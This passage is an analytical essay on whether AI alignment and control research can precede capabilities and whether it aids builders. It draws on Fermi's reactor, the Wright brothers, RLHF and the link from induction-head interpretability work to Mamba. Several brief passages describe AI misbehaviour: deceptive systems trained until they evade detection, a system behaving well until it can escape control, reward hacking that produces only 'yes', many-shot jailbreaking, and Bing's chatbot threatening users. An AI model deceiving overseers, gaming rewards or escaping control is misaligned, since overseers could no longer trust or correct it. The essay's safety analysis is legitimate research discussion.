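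With k still at 1.001, the power takes about 85 seconds to grow by a factor of e, or about a minute in a fuller calculation that follows several groups of late neutrons separately. Either way, an operator has time to push a rod back in. For a reaction time of one second, cT from the earlier limits on controlling unstable systems is about 10 without the late neutrons but less than 0.02 with them.

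This works only if the chain reaction can't keep going without the late neutrons. The prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, multiply by 0.9935k in each generation. At k = 1.001 this is about 0.9945, so the prompt neutrons alone would die out, and the reaction can't grow until the late ones arrive. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. At k = 1.01, the power would grow by a factor of e about every 0.03 seconds. Operators therefore have to keep k below about 1.0065. Plutonium-239 releases fewer late neutrons, so its margin above 1 is only about a third as large.

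Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod out by hand, a little at a time. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step, as Fermi had calculated, until the final step, when it kept rising. Fermi let the power reach about half a watt before shutting the reactor down.

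His team had already learned a lot from about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none of which could sustain a reaction. When k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. As the team added layers to the full-sized pile, they could plot one divided by the neutron count and extend the line to zero. This let them estimate, while the pile was still harmless, how big it would be when k reached 1 and the danger began.

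Knowledge of the late neutrons is largely control-only, since a chain reaction can run without them. But Roberts found them while studying fission, which builders also needed to understand, and Fermi's team planned the reactor and its controls together. So the case refutes the claim that control can't be worked out until the machine exists, but not the overlap premise. It also involved some luck, since nobody designed the delay and reactors would have been far harder to control if uranium had released all its neutrons immediately.

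### What nobody foresaw at Hanford

Fermi's team did not foresee everything. In September 1944, engineers started the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. It ran for some hours at several million watts. Then the power began to fall, even though the operators pulled the control rods further out, and the reaction stopped. They restarted it the next day, but the same thing happened.

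The physicist John Wheeler helped work out why. Some of the atoms left over from fission turn into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely strongly. Xenon built up until it pushed k below 1. Since half of it decays in about nine hours, the reactor recovered after sitting idle. Wheeler had worried that some product of fission might absorb too many neutrons, but nobody had known about this one. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice its effect.

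Physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 channels for uranium. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had insisted on a margin and provided 2,004. The operators loaded the extra channels, which raised k enough to overcome the xenon. The engineers had needed to know only that something might make k lower than the physicists expected, not what it would be.

The spare channels would have been useless against an unexpected rise in k, which would also have been more dangerous. The xenon at Hanford only shut the reactor down. At Chernobyl in 1986, xenon again held the power down, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate, which left the reactor in a state where its power could surge.

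### Safeguards published with the invention

Biologists also tried to plan ahead for gene drives. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that an organism passes to nearly all its offspring instead of about half. It can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the organisms survive. Scientists might use one to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but the change could cross borders and be difficult to reverse.

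In 2014, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues explained that new gene-editing tools could make gene drives practical in many species. In the same papers they proposed safeguards, including strict laboratory containment, additional drives that could undo unwanted changes, and public discussion before any release. Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier published the first working example based on these tools, in fruit flies, early in 2015. Later that year, researchers from several groups agreed on recommendations for containing such experiments.

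Esvelt's team foresaw the main danger before anyone had released a drive, when people could still change course easily, so in that respect they avoided Collingridge's dilemma. But some of the safeguards were only ideas. A second drive meant to undo the first would also have to spread through the wild, and it would leave some of its own changes behind. In 2017, Esvelt publicly warned that standard drives were too likely to spread beyond their targets to suit most conservation work.

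Anyone who read about the safeguards also read about the technology, because the team could not easily have asked the public to discuss gene drives without describing them. How much this helped builders depends on how soon others would have had the idea. Gantz and Bier had been working independently, so the idea probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long.

### Endgame safety

AI researchers disagree about how much safety work can usefully be done in advance. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes discusses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that could work things out and get things done as flexibly as people can. *Endgame safety* is his term for the safety work that remains when people are already experimenting with AGI algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. Some work has to wait until then. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a particular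 line of an AGI's code would do until somebody has written the line. Byrnes doubts that anyone denies this, and he accepts that there is no sharp boundary between endgame safety and earlier work.

The case for waiting is that later researchers will know more about how AGI works and will probably have early versions to test, so they will make better use of the same resources. Byrnes replies that they will also be short of time, because if they delay, someone less careful may go ahead. Hiring more people won't make up for this, because qualified researchers are scarce and some work takes years however many people do it. Developing new concepts takes time, and so does convincing others of them, as supporters of evolution and plate tectonics found. Researchers may also need complicated tools, which take time to build and debug.

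Byrnes also thinks that early hints about safety could influence which kind of AGI people try to build. Once one approach is nearly finished, a safer one would struggle to catch up. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it favours early work even if that work is less accurate. Seeing a failure also doesn't tell researchers how to fix it. If they had a deceptive AI, they might train it until they stopped catching it, and so make it better at deceiving them. They might also realise too late to start again that the whole approach was wrong.

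Some people go further and want the endgame to start sooner. Byrnes compares this to putting safety researchers into hibernation for years they could have spent working. He takes more seriously an argument he finds in posts by Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah, that if AGI comes sooner, there may be less spare computing power when it arrives, so its abilities may grow more gradually and researchers may have longer to deal with it. Byrnes thinks this depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI will be overcome last. He also expects that there is already more than enough computing power for a rapid transition once somebody knows how to build AGI.

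One reader complained in the comments that Byrnes was attacking a view hardly anyone held. Sotala's claim was that advancing capabilities now would allow a longer period for more effective alignment research, which is different from hibernating. Byrnes revised the post and said he regretted its tone. The objection is fair, but Sotala's supporters still have to show that the later period would be longer.

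Another commenter thought secrecy was the real issue, because engineers can't solve a problem they aren't free to discuss. Byrnes had said he withheld some of his ideas about how AGI might work from other safety researchers, in case the ideas were right and helped people build it sooner. He answered the commenter with a hypothetical secret, X, that is essential for building AGI and would also lead to an alignment idea, Y. He argued that somebody will eventually publish X, and safety researchers can work on Y once that happens. Until then, they can do other useful work or plan for each possible answer. If a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on Y.

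This reply concedes that some alignment work depends on knowledge that builders don't yet have. A commenter who agreed with Byrnes conceded this too, writing that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would eventually have stopped making progress. So early work may be valuable even if it eventually stalls. The commenter thought the field was very far from that point, but gave no way to measure how far.

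Another objection is that waiting could bring more companies into the race. One commenter imagined a period before AGI when AI systems would do much of the research. If three companies had the best models and one of them concentrated on safety, perhaps a third of this automated research would be about safety. If two more big companies and three start-ups caught up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth, so it could be safer for this period to come sooner. The commenter acknowledged that this assumed AI could do useful alignment research while still safe to use. Such AI might not be able to produce the new theoretical ideas that problems such as deception seem to require. The objection also assumes that the other companies would care little about safety.

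Byrnes has cited Fermi's control rods as an example of control that came before the machine. A sceptic answered that the idea of a rod was easy and that almost all the effort went into making one that worked. Byrnes then imagined Fermi still searching for a material that absorbs neutrons while a rival company purified uranium and built bigger piles, supposedly to give him something to test. The piles would not help, because Fermi could already test materials without them and needed more time. Byrnes would not be surprised if 90 per cent of the useful hours of AGI safety work fell in the endgame. Even then, a later endgame would leave more time for the other 10 per cent.

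### The first attempt that matters

A theory of control worked out early may still be wrong. In his 2023 essay, Soares treats this as a separate obstacle from the overlap between alignment and capabilities. He argues that most theories fail the first time people depend on them. For AI, that is when a system first has a real chance to overpower the people in charge of it, and if the theory fails then, they may not get to correct it and try again.

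Experts who have already built similar machines can make this kind of mistake. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting it to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in its fuel, would contribute little, but it contributed a great deal, and the force was about 15 million tons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

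A theory can fail even if each part of it is probably right. If it rests on ten independent assumptions and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. If the machine has enough margin to still work when any one assumption is false, the chance of success rises to about 91 per cent. The spare channels at Hanford provided such a margin, though only against errors in one direction. For an AI system, people would need to know which errors to guard against.

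Fermi's team could trust their theory partly because the same equations applied just below k = 1 and just above it, so they could use a harmless pile to predict how a working reactor would behave. A weaker AI system may be a poor guide to a stronger one if the stronger one has options that the weaker one lacked. One reason MacIntyre gives for the unpredictability of human affairs is that they resemble a game in which players conceal information and exploit each other's ignorance. An AI system that understood its overseers' plans might do the same, whereas neutrons don't. Developers can often forecast how much a model's average error will fall with more training, but they have no comparable measurement for predicting, while the model is still harmless, what it will do when it could escape their control.

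## When solving control completes the machine

A chain reaction can run with nobody controlling it, but an aeroplane soon crashes if nobody can balance it. Learning to control a machine that can't work without control is most of the work of building it. If most technologies are like the aeroplane, a society can't fund research on control while holding back research on building, because the two are largely the same research.

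### The Wright brothers

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), an address to engineers in Chicago, the bicycle maker Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into those of wings, of power, and of balance and steering. He considered the first two largely solved. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself off the ground, but it failed because nobody could balance and steer it. He predicted that once somebody solved this problem, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced him, agreed that stability had to come before the motor. Engines were no longer the main obstacle, since the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years.

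A glider balances when its *centre of pressure*, the point through which the push of the air effectively acts, coincides with its centre of gravity. Every gust moves the centre of pressure. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal restored balance by shifting his body under the wings, and made some 2,000 glides this way before he died in a fall in 1896. The Wrights calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. They wanted much more practice, and a quicker way to restore balance than moving the pilot.

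Their 1900 glider had a small horizontal surface in front, which the pilot tilted to go up or down. The pilot could also twist the wings so that one end met the wind at a steeper angle and lifted more. These controls worked better than the brothers had expected, but the wings produced less lift. According to published tables, the glider should have carried a man in a wind of 21 miles per hour with its wings at an angle of 3 degrees. It actually needed a wind of about 25 miles per hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. The brothers got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had hoped for.

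In 1901 the Wrights built a glider with 308 square feet of wing, about twice as much as Lilienthal's. Nobody had thought a glider that large could be controlled, but the Wrights steered with the wings themselves, so they hoped size would matter less. They also gave the wings a deeper curve. On the glider's first successful flight, the pilot needed the full power of the front surface to keep it from diving into the ground or climbing until it stalled.

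The cause turned out to be the wings. As a curved wing meets the wind at a smaller and smaller angle, its centre of pressure moves forward, and the Wrights had designed the front surface to counteract this. But below a certain angle the centre of pressure moves rapidly backwards, so the front surface was making things worse. The brothers confirmed this by flying one wing as a kite, whose front edge pulled up in a light wind and down in a strong one. They flattened the curve, the glider responded properly again, and they made glides of up to 389 feet. They had lost control because they didn't know enough about wings, which builders also needed to understand.

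The glider still had only about a third of the lift the Wrights had calculated. *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, a history of their experiments, describes how they came to suspect Lilienthal's data, which other researchers took for granted. That winter they built a wind tunnel and compared about 200 small wings of different shapes. They used the results to give their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings.

One problem with steering remained. When the pilot twisted the wings, the wing that lifted more also met more resistance, which could swing the glider the wrong way. The brothers added a fixed vertical tail, but the glider sometimes slid sideways into the sand. They then hinged the tail and linked it to the wires that twisted the wings. The pilot could now control all three ways an aircraft can rotate: *pitch* (nose up or down), *roll* (one wing up, the other down) and *yaw* (nose left or right). They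 made hundreds of glides that autumn, the longest more than 600 feet.

The engine came last. Wilbur had estimated in 1901 that 6 horsepower would be enough and that such an engine was entirely feasible. In 1903 the brothers' mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one of about 12 horsepower in roughly six weeks. The brothers had more trouble with the propellers, until they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and designed it from their wind-tunnel results. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest of 852 feet.

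Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had concentrated on power. In 1896 one of his unpiloted, engine-driven models flew about 3,300 feet in a spiral, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. He then simply scaled the models up to carry a person and devoted most of his attention to the engine, according to *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces a National Air and Space Museum text. The engine produced 52.4 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights', but the aircraft crashed on take-off on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

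Langley's aircraft had no way of controlling roll, according to On Verticality's blog post *Samuel Langley's Aerodrome*. But it broke up at launch, before its pilot could try to control it in flight. The museum's text describes it as structurally weak and aerodynamically unsound. Langley's failure therefore shows that a powerful engine was not enough, but it is only weak evidence about steering.

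### Two readings of the Wrights' success

People who want AI developers to slow down sometimes cite the Wright brothers, who learned to steer before they added an engine. A commenter under Soares's essay found this funny, because the brothers spent years making better gliders. They tested the accepted figures, found many of them wrong and collected their own. Once the glider was good enough, they solved the steering problem quickly. On this reading, if "airplane control researchers" had insisted that nobody improve aircraft until steering was solved, they would have kept anyone from solving it.

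The 1900 glider supports the first reading, because its controls worked well while its wings were still poor. The brothers had already thought of twisting the wings and tried it on a kite in 1899, so steering was not a by-product of better lift. But the trouble in 1901 supports the commenter, and so does the movable tail, which the brothers added only after the wind-tunnel tests. They needed a glider that stayed up long enough for them to find out what was wrong with the steering.

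The Wright brothers left only the engine until last. They had to improve the wings earlier because they could learn to balance only in the air. An engine would have taught them little about balance and would have made a crash worse. Their case therefore supports postponing the kinds of power that control research can do without. The engine's equivalent in AI is hard to identify, because developers train a model's abilities and its aims in the same process. The closest is perhaps computing power, since researchers can study a small model before anyone trains a large one.

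The Wrights could also wait because a rival who neglected control was likely to wreck his own machine. Langley had money from the army and a far better engine, but he gained nothing by hurrying. A company that neglects alignment, by contrast, may have an excellent product to sell in the meantime.

### How others used the Wrights' work

The brothers made their early work public. Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* lists summaries of the 1901 address published in *Engineering Magazine* and *Scientific American* in early 1902. Wilbur's account of the 1902 glides appeared in August 1903, four months before the first powered flight, according to The Henry Ford's *Pamphlet, "Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight," Wilbur Wright, 1903*.

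Others were slow to use it. Chanute told French enthusiasts about the gliders in 1903, and they built their own, but most paid little attention to roll. In January 1908, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris by skidding round the turns with his wings nearly level. That August, Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans and banked smoothly through tight turns. Within months Farman had fitted his aircraft with *ailerons*, hinged flaps that control roll. In July 1909, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in an aircraft with twisting wings, and a month later Farman flew 180 kilometres in about three hours. Better engines also helped, but the French had been improving their engines for years without learning to turn properly.

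So the access premise held for the Wrights' work, but only after several years. Builders who could have read about the method adopted it only after they saw what it did. The controls also worked for anyone who learned to fly. The United States Army bought a Wright aeroplane in 1909, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Someone worried about aerial bombing in 1901 would have had no reason to welcome a solution to the steering problem.

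### Watt's governor

Steam engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712, and a pump still works if its speed varies. A cotton mill needs a steadier speed, because the threads break when the machinery speeds up. In 1788 James Watt fitted an engine with a *governor*, in which two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the valve that lets in steam. Watt adapted the governor from similar devices in windmills, without any theory of feedback, and it helped make the steam engine suitable for mills.

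Many later engines *hunted*, repeatedly speeding up and slowing down instead of settling. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) gave equations for small departures from the steady speed and the conditions under which those departures die away. For a simple engine with a governor like Watt's, one condition is that the governor has enough friction relative to the weight of its balls. A mechanic who made the bearings smoother could therefore make the engine harder to control. By 1868, builders had been selling engines with governors for eighty years and adjusting them by trial and error.

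The model premise fails for the ordinary work of these engines, because their builders controlled them reliably without a theory of how they worked. When an engine hunted, they could see it, change something and try again. Maxwell's theory was most useful for predicting, before anyone built a governor, whether it would hunt.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI has its own example of a control method that made the technology more useful. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by rewarding its attempts that go well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people's judgements. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and first applied it to simple robots and video games. He expected most practical approaches to alignment to involve people judging what an AI system does, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Researchers couldn't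 test the more elaborate versions until they had a simple one that worked.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When somebody asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used an algorithm to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would rate highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

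The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time when both models had 175 billion. The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

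The large model, GPT-3, already knew at least as much as the small one, but customers had trouble getting it to use many of its abilities. When the request included a few examples of what the customer wanted, the contractors' preference for the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 per cent. RLHF even lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", though they removed much of it by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF mainly made the model more useful, and as Nielsen argues, usefulness attracts the money that pays for stronger models.

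InstructGPT's training method did not add much protection against misuse. Ouyang and colleagues think the greatest limitation of their models may be that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to write something toxic, InstructGPT produced text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Like the Wrights' controls, the method gave control to whoever was using the machine.

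### How much RLHF sped up the industry

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, considered whether his work had done more harm than good. His "wild guess" was that his contributions to RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that leaving models hard to use would have hidden how capable they were and made later progress more abrupt.

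A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. The critic doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because the only other company that had set it up was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

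Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the effect of investment than they first appeared to. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the release had started a race between Microsoft and Google. If the critic was right and such effects added up, a dozen similar releases would bring AGI forward by about two to four years.

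Both were guessing, and Christiano was assessing his own work. The closest they had to an experiment was a comparison of two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data too. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023 and apparently hadn't been trained with RLHF. Others blamed poor training, or the chatbot's access to web pages that users could fill with misleading text. None of this shows how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF.

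Another commenter argued that the work could not have done any good. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that even if a method is inevitable, researchers who have it earlier can start on the next problem earlier. He also said that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. His point about timing is a fair reply to the claim that the work made no difference, but it applies equally to the harm, since companies could also sell better products earlier.

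### Reinforcement learning without the human judges

Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models largely to make them more capable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model released in January 2025, learned to solve mathematics and programming problems from rewards for correct answers. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this reinforcement learning used only 3.75 per cent as much computing power as the model's initial training, but developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning "massively".

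The electronics company Xiaomi describes a recent example in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). At each step of training, its model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. Automatic tests checked whether a program worked, and an AI grader compared the attempts to reward better and shorter solutions. By Xiaomi's own figures, this training raised the score of the larger of its two models on a programming benchmark from 58.4 to 72.6 and cost $2.6 million.

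RLHF is only partly responsible for this. Reinforcement learning is much older and had already produced programs that beat people at board games. The idea specific to RLHF, a model of what people prefer, is unnecessary when a test can check the answer. But OpenAI's alignment researchers showed that reinforcement learning worked on large language models, and others probably learned from their experience.

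Even with human judges, the two aims were hard to separate. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that researchers often called people's preferences about tasks "human values". Users prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains a model on these preferences may mostly be making it smarter.

### Failures that customers notice

Builders have to solve a control problem themselves when its failures spoil ordinary use. The commenter who wrote about the Wrights once trained a language model to write text that a second model would approve. The second model answered "yes" or "no", and was more likely to answer "yes" if the text already contained that word. The first model became more agreeable, then began every sentence with "yes", and eventually wrote only "yes". AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the model earns a high reward without doing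 what its developers wanted. No customer would pay for such a model, so any developer would fix it. Xiaomi built several layers of defence against reward hacking into its training for much the same reason.

Builders have less reason to prevent failures that are rare or that mainly hurt other people. On nineteenth-century American steamboats, crews sometimes tied down the boiler's safety valve to get more steam. A governor made an engine more useful, but a safety valve limited how hard the crew could run the engine, and they could usually disable the valve without consequences. After many explosions, Congress set up a federal inspection service in 1852.

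Early aeroplanes also went on sale several years before pilots knew how to recover from a *spin*, in which the aircraft falls nose down while turning. Pilots who entered one usually died. In August 1912 a British naval officer, Wilfred Parke, got out of a spin near the ground by turning the rudder against it, and witnesses recorded what he had done. The Wrights' controls were enough for ordinary flying, but they did not give pilots control in the strict sense, which includes conditions nobody has tried.

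Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a system works with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. A chatbot with two nines could sell very well. But if an AI system with four nines has 10,000 independent opportunities to do something irreversible, there is about a 63 per cent chance that it does so at least once. With six nines the chance falls to about 1 per cent, but a customer who used the system a few hundred times probably wouldn't notice the difference.

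Hostile users make average performance an even worse guide, because they search for cases where a system fails. An AI system that deliberately behaved well until it could escape its developers' control would also do well in ordinary use, and might sell as well as an honest one.

Work on rare failures can also add less to a system's power. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of *anomaly detection*, in which a system recognises that an input is unlike anything it has seen before. Models that classify images more accurately tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure both effects whenever they test a new method.

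The overlap premise is therefore strongest for the control that customers already demand, where builders have a commercial reason to keep up. It is weaker for protection against rare or hostile conditions, so researchers can often publish work on such protection without helping builders much. But they may also have to persuade builders to use it, as Congress did with steamboat owners.

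## Whether builders gain first from research into how AI systems work

Soares predicts that interpretability will reveal flaws in an AI system's architecture before it reveals flaws in the system's aims. The field's history since 2022 offers a test of this prediction, and so of the order premise. It also tests the access premise, because builders can only use findings that reach them.

### Induction heads

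The best-documented case begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Most language models are *transformers*, which process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, a transformer uses *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier tokens that seem relevant. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, the induction head raises the predicted probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

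This takes two heads. The first attaches a record of the previous token to each token, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head searches for a token with a record of "cat", finds "sat" and copies it. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain *in-context learning*, the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They measured it by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. In every transformer they studied that had more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context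 learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational.

Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads out of concern for safety. A model that learns from its prompt may behave unexpectedly after a long one, even though nobody has retrained it. In 2024, other researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this danger by filling prompts with hundreds of invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions. Several companies' models then answered harmful questions too. Knowing about induction heads did not by itself provide a defence.

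### H3, Hyena and Mamba

Builders found a use for the same work within ten months. Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. A *state space model* avoids this by carrying forward a memory of fixed size, called the *state*:

x_i = Ax_(i−1) + Bu_i

y_i = Cx_i + Du_i

Here u_i is the current token, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are numbers or tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were still worse at language than transformers.

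To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They linked both tests to Olsson and colleagues' explanation of in-context learning. In the induction test, the model reads a sequence containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and has to answer "2".

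Two existing kinds of state space model did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens, so they designed a layer, H3, to do both. It contains one state space model that remembers the last few tokens and another that can store a token for the rest of the sequence. When "2" comes straight after "a", one multiplication puts the "2" in the long-term store, and another retrieves it when "a" appears again.

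| | Induction test, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | |

*Perplexity* measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Gated State Spaces had a perplexity 3.4 higher than the transformer's, while H3's was 0.4 higher.

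In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to work out which properties of attention a less computationally demanding replacement should have. One is that the calculation a layer performs depends on the text it receives. Their replacement, Hyena, matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20 per cent less computation in training. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it was about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

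The most influential of these designs is Mamba. In earlier state space models, A and B are the same for every token. Suppose the state is a single number and x_i = 0.5x_(i−1) + u_i. Every token's contribution halves at each step, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left, whether the token was an important name or a comma. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let these numbers depend on the current token. In simplified form,

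x_i = a(u_i)x_(i−1) + b(u_i)u_i

The model can learn to set a close to 1 and b close to 0 for a comma, which leaves the memory almost unchanged, and to make b larger for a name. Gu and Dao used the induction test and a copying test to explain why a model needs to adjust these values for each token. They reported that Mamba could solve such tests on sequences of more than a million tokens. It generated text five times as fast as comparable transformers, and a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

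One reader thought the result on long sequences was somewhat misleading, because a memory of fixed size can't hold an unlimited amount of text. Recording a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a memory of a million bits can hold at most about 64,000 such tokens, whereas a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens. Adding a little attention helps. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer can together solve the selective copying test for every input.

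These cases support the order premise, though not quite in the way Soares predicted. He expected people who looked inside a system to find its flaws. Olsson and colleagues helped explain why transformers work well, and builders used that explanation to find flaws in competing architectures.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

The designers of H3 and Hyena cited the research on induction heads as a core motivation, and confirmed this when other researchers asked them. But they might have arrived at the same designs without it. If interpretability research brought Mamba forward by a month, builders gained only that month from it.

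Research on induction heads probably deserves only a little credit for H3. *Zoology* (2023) reports that researchers were working on systems capable of associative recall in 1969, and that by 2014 they were using tests very similar to *Zoology*'s on neural networks. Fu and colleagues could therefore have discovered much of the weakness without knowing about induction heads. They also name linear attention, an earlier design, as an inspiration for H3, and took H3's multiplications from it.

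The test results don't predict performance on real language very well either. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but had a worse perplexity on web text. When Fu and colleagues replaced two of the layers with attention, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 of H3's perplexity, down from a gap of 3.0. So H3's special design mattered much less once the model had some attention.

On the other hand, *Zoology* describes *mechanistic design*, in which researchers use explanations of how existing networks work to design new ones. *Geometric SSM* (2025) continues this practice by comparing a new architecture with Mamba on the induction test and on a harder version that requires the model to recognise a series of tokens instead of a single marker. Even if interpretability contributed little to the first such test, it may have convinced designers that the test was the right one to use.

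Some of the influence of research into how AI systems work may be impossible to trace. In an online discussion, one commenter compared it to a popular linear algebra textbook. Many of the best machine learning researchers learned from the book, and it probably improved their work, but nobody could name an algorithm that came from it. Another commenter replied that the most useful intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere.

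Builders also learn from less formal ways of looking inside networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts these as interpretability too, and credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". It mentions *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of attention even though they contain little useful information. If an attention head gives an earlier token j a score of s_j, the weight of that token is

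e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can look at. The weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Many models learn to put it on the first token. In 2023, researchers found that models broke down on long texts if the software deleted the first few tokens to save memory, and that keeping four of them solved the problem.

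OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each attention head a learned number b and add e^b to the denominator when computing how much weight the head gives each token. If a head sees two irrelevant tokens with scores of 0, each would normally get half the weight. With b = 4, each gets less than 2 per cent, and the remaining weight goes to no token. Here builders used an observation about the inside of a network to improve its design, and it is hard to see what researchers working on control gained.

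### Whether the gains lasted

In 2023, some researchers were reassured that ideas like H3 had not improved the best models. One wrote that such claims had led to no real advance in capabilities, especially none that persisted as models grew. The objection was fair, because designers often announce replacements for attention that work in small models but fail in large ones. After Mamba appeared, an interpretability researcher who had made a similar argument admitted that the argument now felt substantially weaker.

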